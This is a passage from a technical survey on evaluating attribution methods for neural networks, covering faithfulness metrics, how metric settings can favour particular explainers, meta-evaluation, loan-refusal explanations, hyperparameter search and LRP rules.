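The amount of damage can also distort a comparison directly. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in two metrics for language models, *soft sufficiency* and *soft comprehensiveness*. Zhao and Shan proposed these in 2024 to avoid the abrupt damage of deleting every word below a cutoff. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$ (between 0 and 1) and sets the vectors of the other words to zero. Soft comprehensiveness instead removes each word with probability $s_i$.

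Both metrics then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from the original probabilities after this random removal, and $\Delta_0$ the distance after setting every word to zero. The scores are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0} \qquad\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}$$

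and higher is better for both.

An explainer that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. Suppose one map gives four words scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Both maps rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 0.88 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. The second will tend to look more sufficient because the model receives more of the text.

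Huang and Chan correct for this by choosing a target share $\pi$ and raising every score to a power $\alpha$ that makes the average equal to it:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. In the example, a target of 0.4 requires $\alpha = ½$ for the first map, which turns its scores into exactly those of the second. Huang and Chan compute the metric for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

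The correction changed the ranking drastically. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own explainer, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks out one word's representation at a time inside the model.

| Explainer | Words kept on average, old metric | Soft sufficiency, old metric | Soft sufficiency, equal shares kept |
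|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Under the old metric, random scores came second of eight, just behind Grad-ELLM, because they kept the most words. When every method kept the same share of words, random scores came last and Value Zeroing rose from last place to second. The high rank of random scores under the old metric is convincing evidence that it measured something other than the quality of the explanations.

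The new results are harder to interpret. Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness over five datasets on Llama (0.919, against 0.887 for the next best), but without BoolQ its average falls to 0.550 and Value Zeroing leads with 0.568. Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM's layer count on these same metrics, separately for each dataset and model, while most of the other explainers ran on default settings.

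The BoolQ scores on Llama are all above 1.5, including 1.89 for random attribution scores. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the model's output more than blanking out the entire text. Lost information can't easily explain that, but a reaction to garbled text could.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that reuses the attention weights from the intact text, so that only the content of the removed words is missing. A language model uses these weights to determine how much each word draws on the others, and they normally change when words are removed. With the weights reused, the BoolQ scores on Llama fell to between 0.57 and 0.70, which suggests that the shifting weights had caused much of the excess. Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh of nine on average comprehensiveness. But reusing the weights didn't help everywhere. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, another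 open model, it raised the comprehensiveness of random scores on short film-review sentences from 0.47 to 1.03. The model was also never trained on the attention weights of one text combined with the contents of another.

Huang and Chan acknowledge that equalising the amount of text doesn't make the remaining text more natural. Their metric still sets word vectors to zero, which was one of the more damaging options in Hase and colleagues' tests on BERT. On the short film-review sentences, most explainers beat random scores on sufficiency only when the input kept at least half of its words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the explainers ranked the top words badly or the model needs more context than a few isolated words provide.

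## How far does the winner depend on the metric and its settings?

When Huang and Chan made every explainer keep the same share of the text, random scores fell from second place to last. They had changed only how the metric worked. For a typical deletion metric, an evaluator has to choose at least four settings:

- the batch size, which is the number of features removed per step
- the replacement value
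- the summary that turns the curve into one number, usually the area under it or the correlation between the outputs and the attribution removed at each step
- the normalisation, which rescales each map before scoring

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, point out that published papers differ on these choices, so a researcher can defend any of several options. They measured how much a researcher could gain by picking the options that suit their preferred explainer.

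### Settings chosen to suit an explainer

They wrote the choice as two optimisation problems. Let $F(e, a)$ be the score of explanation $e$ under metric settings $a$, with higher scores better, and let $A$ be the set of settings that a researcher could defend in print. *Intra-manipulation* raises the score of one explainer, $m$:

$$\max_{a \in A} \; F(e_m, a)$$

*Inter-manipulation* raises its score relative to its rivals:

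$$\max_{a \in A} \; \Big[ F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a) \Big]$$

The model, the images and the maps stay the same throughout.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. They used LeNet, a small network, for small images (1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 items of clothing from FashionMNIST and 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST). They used a ResNet18 for 100 ImageNet photographs. They scored each method by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

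The set $A$ contained three batch sizes (14, 28 or 56 pixels; for ImageNet, 112, 224 or 448), three replacement values (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blur), and normalisation on or off. That makes 18 combinations, but only nine may be distinct, because rescaling a map doesn't change the order of its pixels. The default was the middle batch size with uniform noise and no normalisation.

On the digits, changing the replacement value was enough to change the winner:

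| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Gradient saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last with noise and first with blur. A paper could therefore promote LRP by reporting accurate results for blur, or promote saliency by reporting accurate results for noise.

Intra-manipulation lowered every explainer's score on every dataset, by between 66% and 82%. (The paper mentions an improvement of as much as 130%, but a score that can't go below zero can't fall by more than 100%.) These drops are less alarming than they look, because the published scores appear to be areas that nobody divided by the number of steps. A digit has 784 pixels, which takes 28 steps at the default batch size and 14 at the largest. In one manipulated setting for the digits, all three scores are 48% of their default values, which is about what halving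 the number of steps would produce on its own. A score can therefore fall by roughly half without any map improving relative to another.

Inter-manipulation is the better test because it concerns the comparison between explainers. The table shows which explainer ranked first under the default settings and after each search.

| Dataset | Default | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring saliency | Search favouring KernelSHAP |
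|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| Clothing | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| X-rays | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

In four of the twelve searches, the favoured explainer already ranked first. The search moved it into first place in three of the other eight. Two of those three wins were on the X-rays, by about 0.4 on scores near 20, and the tables have no error bars. Saliency stayed first on clothing and ImageNet whichever explainer the search favoured.

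Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that the outcome of such an evaluation "can not be trusted". That seems right for the digits and X-rays, but too strong for the other two datasets. However, they tested few options. They included no plain colours, and they always used the area as the summary and deleted the whole image. *Back to the Baseline* tested 11 replacement values and found much larger changes in the deletion ranking on an ImageNet network.

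### Pooling the rankings

Their remedy is to rank the explainers under every setting in $A$ and average the ranks, which they call the *Mean Resilience Rank*. With $M$ explainers, the best one under setting $a$ gets a rank $R_m(a)$ of 0 and the worst gets $M-1$:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. Saliency, which won most of the default comparisons, came last.

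These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. With three explainers, the ranks under each setting are 0, ⅓ and ⅔, so the averages in each column should add up to 1, but the X-ray column adds up to 0.91. On ImageNet, LRP's average is 0.26, which is below ⅓ and so means that LRP came first under some settings. Yet the search for settings that favour LRP ended on one where it came second. The tables may contain an error, so it is safer to judge the remedy by its method rather than these numbers.

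In the digit scores, the order from best to worst is saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP under noise and LRP, saliency, KernelSHAP under blur. Pooling these two settings gives saliency 0.17, LRP 0.33 and KernelSHAP 0.50, so saliency wins with the lowest average. If the evaluator adds two blurs of different strengths that rank the explainers as the original blur does, LRP's average falls to 0.17 and saliency's rises to 0.25, so LRP wins. Each blur is easy to defend on its own, and readers may find a result based on four settings more convincing than one based on two.

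The winner also depends on which methods are compared. If KernelSHAP is left out, saliency and LRP each come first in one of the two original settings and second in the other, so saliency no longer leads.

Pooling stops a researcher from reporting only the most flattering setting, but it gives little protection if the researcher chooses the pool after seeing the scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which explainers are included. No complete list of replacement values exists from which to draw a fair sample. The pool Wickstrøm and colleagues used has two kinds of noise and one blur, so noise carries two thirds of the weight. Fixing the pool in advance and publishing the ranking under each setting would help with both problems.

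Pooling also takes more computation. For an ImageNet photograph, the three batch sizes and three replacement values take about 2,360 model runs per map, compared with 225 for the default alone. An average rank over settings is also meaningful only if the settings all measure the same thing, and noise and blur may not.

### Agreement from image to image

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows a distinction from psychological testing between *validity*, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and *reliability*, which means that it gives consistent results. Nobody can check a metric's validity directly without the true attributions. But a valid metric has to be reliable, so evidence that a metric is unreliable counts against its validity.

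They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the explainers, and asked how well the examiners agree. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

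The experiment used one network with 86% accuracy and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The four explainers were gradient saliency, Gradient × Input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). Tomsett and colleagues also scored an edge detector as a control. They computed AOPC in the usual order and in reverse. In the reverse order a low AOPC is good, because removing the lowest-scoring pixels first should barely affect the output. They also computed single deletion for 100 randomly chosen pixels. The table gives alpha for the four explainers, with 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed for AOPC.

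| Metric | Pixels replaced by the mean colour | Pixels replaced by random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single deletion | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest agreement in the study was 0.48, with the edge detector included, which raised agreement because it was consistently near the bottom of that ranking.

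Despite this low agreement, the average scores were very precise, because they covered 10,000 images. But someone can know which explainer does best on average and still have little idea which map to trust for the next photograph. Agreement could be low even with a sound metric, since one explainer may really be better for frogs and another for ships. However, such differences between images can't explain why alpha falls from 0.37 to 0.13 when the maps stay the same and only the replacement colour changes. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the random colours add noise to the scores.

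The two removal orders also gave nearly opposite rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, Gradient × Input or SHAP won, depending on the replacement colour. When the least important were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and Gradient × Input came last. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so a metric on which it does best has a serious problem.

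Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these with the mean colour removes little information. Second, Gradient × Input and SHAP can give negative scores to evidence against the class. The test removes that evidence first, which should raise the output. But on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so its output could rise by almost nothing. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both explainers beat a random order.

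Correlations between metrics are easy to misread for a similar reason. Across images, SHAP's scores for the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A good map scores high on one and low on the other, so unless the researchers reversed one of the signs, the images on which SHAP did well in one test were mostly those on which it did badly in the other. A likely reason is that the network's output falls quickly on some images, whichever pixels are removed first.

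Tomsett and colleagues ran these checks on one small network, and they present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. They recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own data and models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also treats images as examiners to check more recent metrics.

### A different winner for each metric

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found a similar reversal between deletion and insertion. They scored six explainers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, replacing pixels with the mean colour in steps of 5% up to 45% of the image, and tracked the network's accuracy. The table gives the rankings for an ordinary ResNet18, where 1 is best, with their own metric in the last column.

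| Explainer | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Guided Backprop | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient saliency | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The rank correlation between deletion and insertion is −0.83. It is −0.89 for a ResNet18 trained on noisy images and −0.71 for a Bayesian network, which models the uncertainty in its parameters. So the two metrics conflict for more than one model. An earlier study by Nourelahi and colleagues found the same pattern.

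Nielsen and colleagues blame the replaced pixels, which were absent from the networks' training data. The shape of the maps probably also matters. Removing scattered pixels can lower accuracy quickly, but restoring them to a blank image gives the network little to recognise. Restoring a compact region gives it more to recognise, but removing one can lower accuracy more slowly. This would explain why Grad-CAM, whose maps are compact, was the only explainer to beat a random order on insertion but did worse than random on deletion.

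Their alternative, EvalAttAI, doesn't remove anything. It adds a small multiple of the map to the image, repeatedly:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

where $a$ is the map. The faster accuracy falls, the more faithful the map is supposed to be. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad took the top two places on all three CIFAR-10 models, and the paper recommends the plain gradient as the main method for making attribution maps.

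This conclusion is close to circular. By definition, the gradient points in the direction in which a function changes fastest for a small step of a given length, so a metric that takes small steps along the map will tend to favour gradients. Nielsen and colleagues also wrote that they expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful because it doesn't modify the model. The metric is consistent across models, but it would be just as consistent if it measured only sensitivity to small changes. The metric also depends on the scale of the map, because doubling every score doubles the change to the image.

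Later comparisons have not resolved the disagreement among the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of fidelity metrics by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judged some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### Testing the metrics themselves

*Meta-evaluation* is the evaluation of evaluation metrics. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) present MetaQuantus, a software framework for it. They motivate it with an example that ranks three explainers by faithfulness correlation and by pixel flipping. The plain gradient comes first on one metric and last on the other.

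MetaQuantus checks for two kinds of failure:

- *Lack of resilience to noise.* A metric's scores should stay about the same after a change too small to alter the network's prediction.
- *Lack of reactivity.* Its scores should get worse after a change large enough to alter the prediction.

The framework changes either the image or the network. A small image change adds random noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, and a large one adds noise between 0 and 1. A network change multiplies every weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 (small) or 2 (large). The framework then computes and scores new maps.

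The *meta-consistency score* summarises the results. It is the average of four numbers and runs from 0 to 1. Two of the numbers come from a statistical test of whether the scores before and after the change have the same distribution. The test should show no difference after a small change and a clear difference after a large one. The third number is the share of explainers' ranks that stay the same after a small change, and the fourth is the share of scores that get worse after a large one.

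On ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics from five families. Two faithfulness metrics had the highest and lowest meta-consistency, pixel flipping at 0.70 and faithfulness correlation at 0.48. Faithfulness correlation kept only 34% of its ranks after changes to the image too small to see, and 33% after small changes to the network. Pixel flipping kept about 71%. Because the experiment compared three explainers, shuffling them at random would keep a third of the ranks, so faithfulness correlation ranked them no more consistently than chance. It might have done so even without the changes, because it relies on random subsets of pixels.

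Localisation metrics had the opposite problem. After large changes to the network, only 3% of pointing game scores got worse. Hedström and colleagues explain this by the large masks, which a map can hit whatever its quality. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because the pointing game records only hits and misses, so a map that misses both before and after the change counts as a failure to react.

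The overall score is hard to interpret because even a metric that behaved perfectly would tend to get only about 0.88. MetaQuantus scores noise resilience by averaging the p-values of the statistical test. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a perfect metric would tend to get about ½ for this part. In the ImageNet results, 15 of the 20 noise-resilience values lie between 0.45 and 0.60.

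The reactivity test also makes a doubtful assumption. An explainer may describe a network with scrambled weights as accurately as it described the original. A faithfulness metric should then give the new map a good score, but MetaQuantus counts that as a failure.

Hedström and colleagues state that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. In their results, a complexity metric, which measures only how concise a map is, kept 100% of its ranks after small changes. The framework can identify metrics too erratic to separate the explainers and help an evaluator choose among settings, but it can't establish that the most stable setting is the right one.

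### Is disagreement a measurement error?

All this work treats disagreement between metrics as a sign of error, as it would be if thermometers in the same room gave different readings. On this view, better replacement values and more careful procedures should eventually make faithfulness metrics agree.

Shanklin and colleagues think this account is wrong for much of the disagreement. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank maps in opposite orders. The proof uses the four-feature model described earlier and three maps of the same prediction. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only each map's top two features.

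| Scores for features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map is the best on one metric. The numbers are exact, since they involve no sampling or training and the model's output is known for every input. The model is also well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output. More careful measurement would therefore not remove the conflict, as in the three-feature example, where different maps won on deletion and insertion. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are in real networks.

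To locate the source of the disagreement, they write metrics in a common form with three parts:

$$\text{faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\,\omega \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell(\omega)\,\big]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the evaluator compares with the original, $\ell$ is the rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, including these four:

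| Metric | Altered inputs | Assessment of each | How the assessments combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes, whatever the map | Squared error of the map's prediction, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets removed | Fall in output, paired with the subset's total score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The map's top set removed | Fall in output | Only one assessment |
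| AOPC | The map's top sets removed, at several sizes | Fall in output | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in which inputs they compare, while infidelity also uses a different criterion for success. ROAR doesn't fit this scheme because it retrains the model.

From this, Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but people can read the same map as making different claims. Before measuring accuracy, an evaluator has to decide which claim to test, which comparisons to make and how to combine them. They conclude that an evaluator should justify a metric by how people will use the explanation.

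Shanklin and colleagues' argument is convincing for the metrics in the proof. It is weaker as an account of the whole literature, partly because their scheme includes only metrics that score an explanation by the model's outputs. The scheme leaves out the view that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation, which is a disagreement about what faithfulness means. They limit their conclusion accordingly.

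They leave open whether a metric setting is part of the claim or only part of how the claim is measured, and the answer seems to vary from setting to setting. Batch size mostly affects precision, since smaller batches trace the same curve in finer detail. Choosing between deletion and insertion changes the question. Replacement values can do either. Zero and noise produced different winners even for the linear model in *Back to the Baseline*, but the rankings almost agreed once Hesse and colleagues had fine-tuned a network for each value. Pooling results makes sense across settings that affect only precision, because those errors can cancel out, but averaging answers to different questions doesn't have that benefit.

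### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit refusals, where the purpose of an explanation is unusually clear. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice with the "principal reasons" for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes and improve their applications.

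Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a weighted form of faithfulness correlation would.

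They then ask which parts of that metric the setting justifies, and find good support for choosing a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one method suggested in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although its worked example uses a more favourable one, with each input at the 75th percentile.

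The treatment of interacting factors is harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

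The metrics from earlier sections choose different notices for this applicant:

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons named |
|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments, inquiries |
| Largest falls when one factor changes (single deletion) | Credit history, credit use |
| Largest fall when both factors change (comprehensiveness) | Late payments and either credit history or credit use |
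| Highest risk score from the two factors alone (sufficiency) | Late payments, inquiries |

An applicant who can fix two things gains most from the notice chosen by comprehensiveness. Changing its two factors lowers the risk score by 7, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries and 4 for credit history and credit use. Single deletion is better for an applicant looking for a single error. But it fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so single deletion attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

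The regulations require the lender to disclose the real principal reasons, but they don't prescribe a method for selecting them or explain how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to justify it in terms of the notice's purpose of helping applicants. There is much less basis for settling such a question in a benchmark of explainers on ImageNet, which has no applicant, no regulation, and usually no stated use for the maps.

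## How does a search over explainer settings work, and what has it found?

An automated search chooses an explainer's settings by how well the resulting maps score on a metric rather than how they look. The search is only worth doing if changing the settings changes the maps and their scores.

### How much do the settings matter?

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) varied the settings of several explainers on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using four classifiers that all labelled every photograph correctly. Two were ordinary networks (GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), and two were versions of the same networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image.

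One explainer hides one square patch of the image at a time. Bansal and colleagues tested it on a tennis ball against a blank background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because each patch hid too little of the ball to affect the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The best patch size therefore depends on the size of the object, which the user doesn't know in advance.

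Scores for individual photographs also varied, more on localisation than on deletion or insertion. When the researchers changed one setting for the same photograph and network, the standard deviation of the localisation score averaged 51% of its mean for the ordinary networks and 31% for the adversarially trained ones. Changing the patch size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, left the maps almost identical but still produced a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean.

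Averaging over the dataset hides much of this variation. LIME can give a different map for the same photograph when only the random seed changes, but these effects mostly cancel out across photographs. The standard deviation of the average insertion score was 130 times as large when the number of superpixels changed as when the seed changed. It makes sense to search over the number of superpixels but not over seeds, because the best seed's advantage would mostly be luck. A search usually maximises an average score, so it selects one compromise setting for photographs that may need different ones.

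Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can make one model's maps look more like another's, which is a reason to be careful about rewarding smooth maps. As they increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the map for the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient map of the adversarially trained version.

### The search loop

Let $\theta$ be one combination of explainer settings and $\Theta$ the set of combinations under consideration. If $a_\theta(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $q$ is a metric on which higher is better, the search looks for

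$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q\big(a_\theta(x_i),\, x_i\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the sample images. The procedure is:

1. Choose the explainer, the settings to vary and a range of values for each.
2. Choose the sample images and the metric, and fix the metric's own settings.
3. Pick a combination of explainer settings.
4. Compute a map for every sample image.
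5. Score the maps and record the average.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then keep the combination with the best average.

The search leaves the model unchanged and can return only maps that some combination of settings in $\Theta$ produces. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) instead optimises the map itself for the insertion and deletion curves.

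Search methods differ in how they carry out step 3. *Grid search* tries every combination of values from a fixed list, so the number of trials grows quickly with the number of settings. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. At 225 model runs per map and 1,000 images, scoring them all by deletion would take 22.5 billion runs. Computation is an even bigger problem in the related field of training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that methods in that field are highly sensitive to their settings, but that scoring a single combination often requires retraining the model many times.

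*Random search* tries randomly chosen combinations of settings. With two settings and 25 trials, a 5 × 5 grid tests only five values of each setting, while random search can test 25. This helps when only one setting has much effect.

*Bayesian search* uses the scores from earlier trials to choose the next combination. One version fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried combination and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Another, the *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE), divides past trials into good ones and the rest, then proposes values that are common among the good trials and rare among the others. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal with TPE, using 200 trials per run. They chose the settings that minimised the earth mover's distance on a validation set. This distance is the least work needed to move the attribution in a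 map onto the ground-truth mask.

Bayesian search should need fewer trials than a grid search, but a small space of settings is a poor test of this. Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *o-MEGA*, a tool for choosing explainers for language models. TPE, a Bayesian method, took 14 trials to find the same explainer as an exhaustive search of all 35 combinations. But 14 different combinations drawn at random would include the best one 40% of the time, and the exhaustive search took only about 1.1 hours.

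### Searching with several metrics

A search over several metrics can add them into a weighted sum or keep them separate. Keeping them separate requires a way to compare combinations of settings that are better on some metrics and worse on others. One combination *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of combinations that no other combination dominates.

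The three-feature model used earlier to compare deletion with insertion gives a small example:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-3 | 0.475 | 0.550 | Yes |
| 1-2-3 | 0.525 | 0.575 | Yes |
| 2-3-1 | 0.575 | 0.600 | Yes |
| 3-1-2 | 0.550 | 0.475 | No |
| 3-2-1 | 0.575 | 0.525 | No |
| 1-3-2 | 0.600 | 0.575 | No |

The ranking 1-2-3 dominates all three rankings off the front. Among the three on the front, a better score on one metric always comes with a worse score on the other.

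A weighted sum selects a single ranking, but which one depends on the weights. Here 2-1-3 wins if insertion has less than twice the weight of deletion, and 2-3-1 wins if it has more. At exactly twice the weight, all three rankings on the front tie. The middle one, 1-2-3, never wins outright, so someone who wanted a compromise couldn't get it by adjusting the weights.

A *multi-objective search* looks for the whole front. NSGA-II, a common algorithm for this, keeps a population of combinations, favours those that no other member dominates, and mixes and alters their settings to produce new candidates. The user still has to choose one combination from the front, but can see the trade-offs between them.

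### The gamma rule

LRP is a natural candidate for a search because it can use a different propagation rule in every layer. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues ran a large search of this kind in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They varied the *gamma rule*, which gives extra weight to positive connections. If $a_i$ is the activation of a lower neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ its connection to an upper neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}^+$ the positive part of that connection, the lower neuron's relevance is

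$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic LRP rule, which treats positive and negative contributions alike. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the extra term swamps everything else, and the shares approach

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}$$

so negative connections receive nothing. Using this limit in every layer is equivalent to Excitation Backprop.

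Suppose an upper neuron has two inputs, each with an activation of 1, with weights of 3 and −2 respectively. Its output is 1, and it has a relevance of 1 to pass down.

| $\gamma$ | Relevance of the first input | Relevance of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.06 | −0.06 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 |

The two scores always add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ they are large and opposite in sign, and repeating such a split over many layers can produce a noisy map. A high $\gamma$ avoids this but discards evidence against the class. When $\gamma$ is infinite, the second input gets zero relevance, although removing it would raise the output from 1 to 3.

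### Merging the normalisation layers

LRP maps also depend on how the network's calculation is divided into layers. *Canonization* rewrites a network in a standard form that computes the same function, mainly by merging each batch-normalisation layer into a neighbouring layer.

After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$, divides by a fixed spread, multiplies by a learned scale $s$ and adds a learned shift $t$. Suppose it follows a layer that computes $w^\top x + b$. With a running variance $\sigma^2$ and a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, the two steps together give

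$$s\,\frac{w^\top x + b - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + t = w'^\top x + b'$$

where

$$w' = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,w \qquad\qquad b' = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + t$$

A single layer with weights $w'$ and bias $b'$ can therefore replace both. The replacement leaves outputs, gradients and Integrated Gradients maps the same for every input, but it can change LRP maps because LRP distributes relevance one layer at a time.

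For example, suppose a layer with weights 3 and −2 receives the inputs 1 and 2. It outputs −1, which a normalisation layer with a negative scale turns into 1. If LRP passes the relevance of 1 back through the normalisation unchanged and then credits only positive contributions, the first input receives all the relevance, even though it lowers the final output. Merging the two layers gives weights −3 and 2, so the same rule credits the second input, which raises the output.

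DenseNets, a family of densely connected networks, are harder to rewrite because a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, comes between the normalisation and the next layer. Pahde and colleagues move the normalisation past the ReLU by changing the ReLU's threshold. If $z$ is the input at which the normalisation outputs zero, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x)) = \mathrm{BN}(\max(x, z))$$

for a positive scale, with $\min$ in place of $\max$ for a negative one. The normalisation can then merge with the layer that follows.

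An earlier paper, *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022), found that canonization had benefits for VGG-16 and ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues extended the test to EfficientNets and DenseNets, using up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They scored faithfulness by region perturbation with a blur. A high complexity score means a concise map, and a low robustness score means a stable one. For randomisation, they compared each map with the map for another randomly chosen class, and a high score means the two maps are similar.

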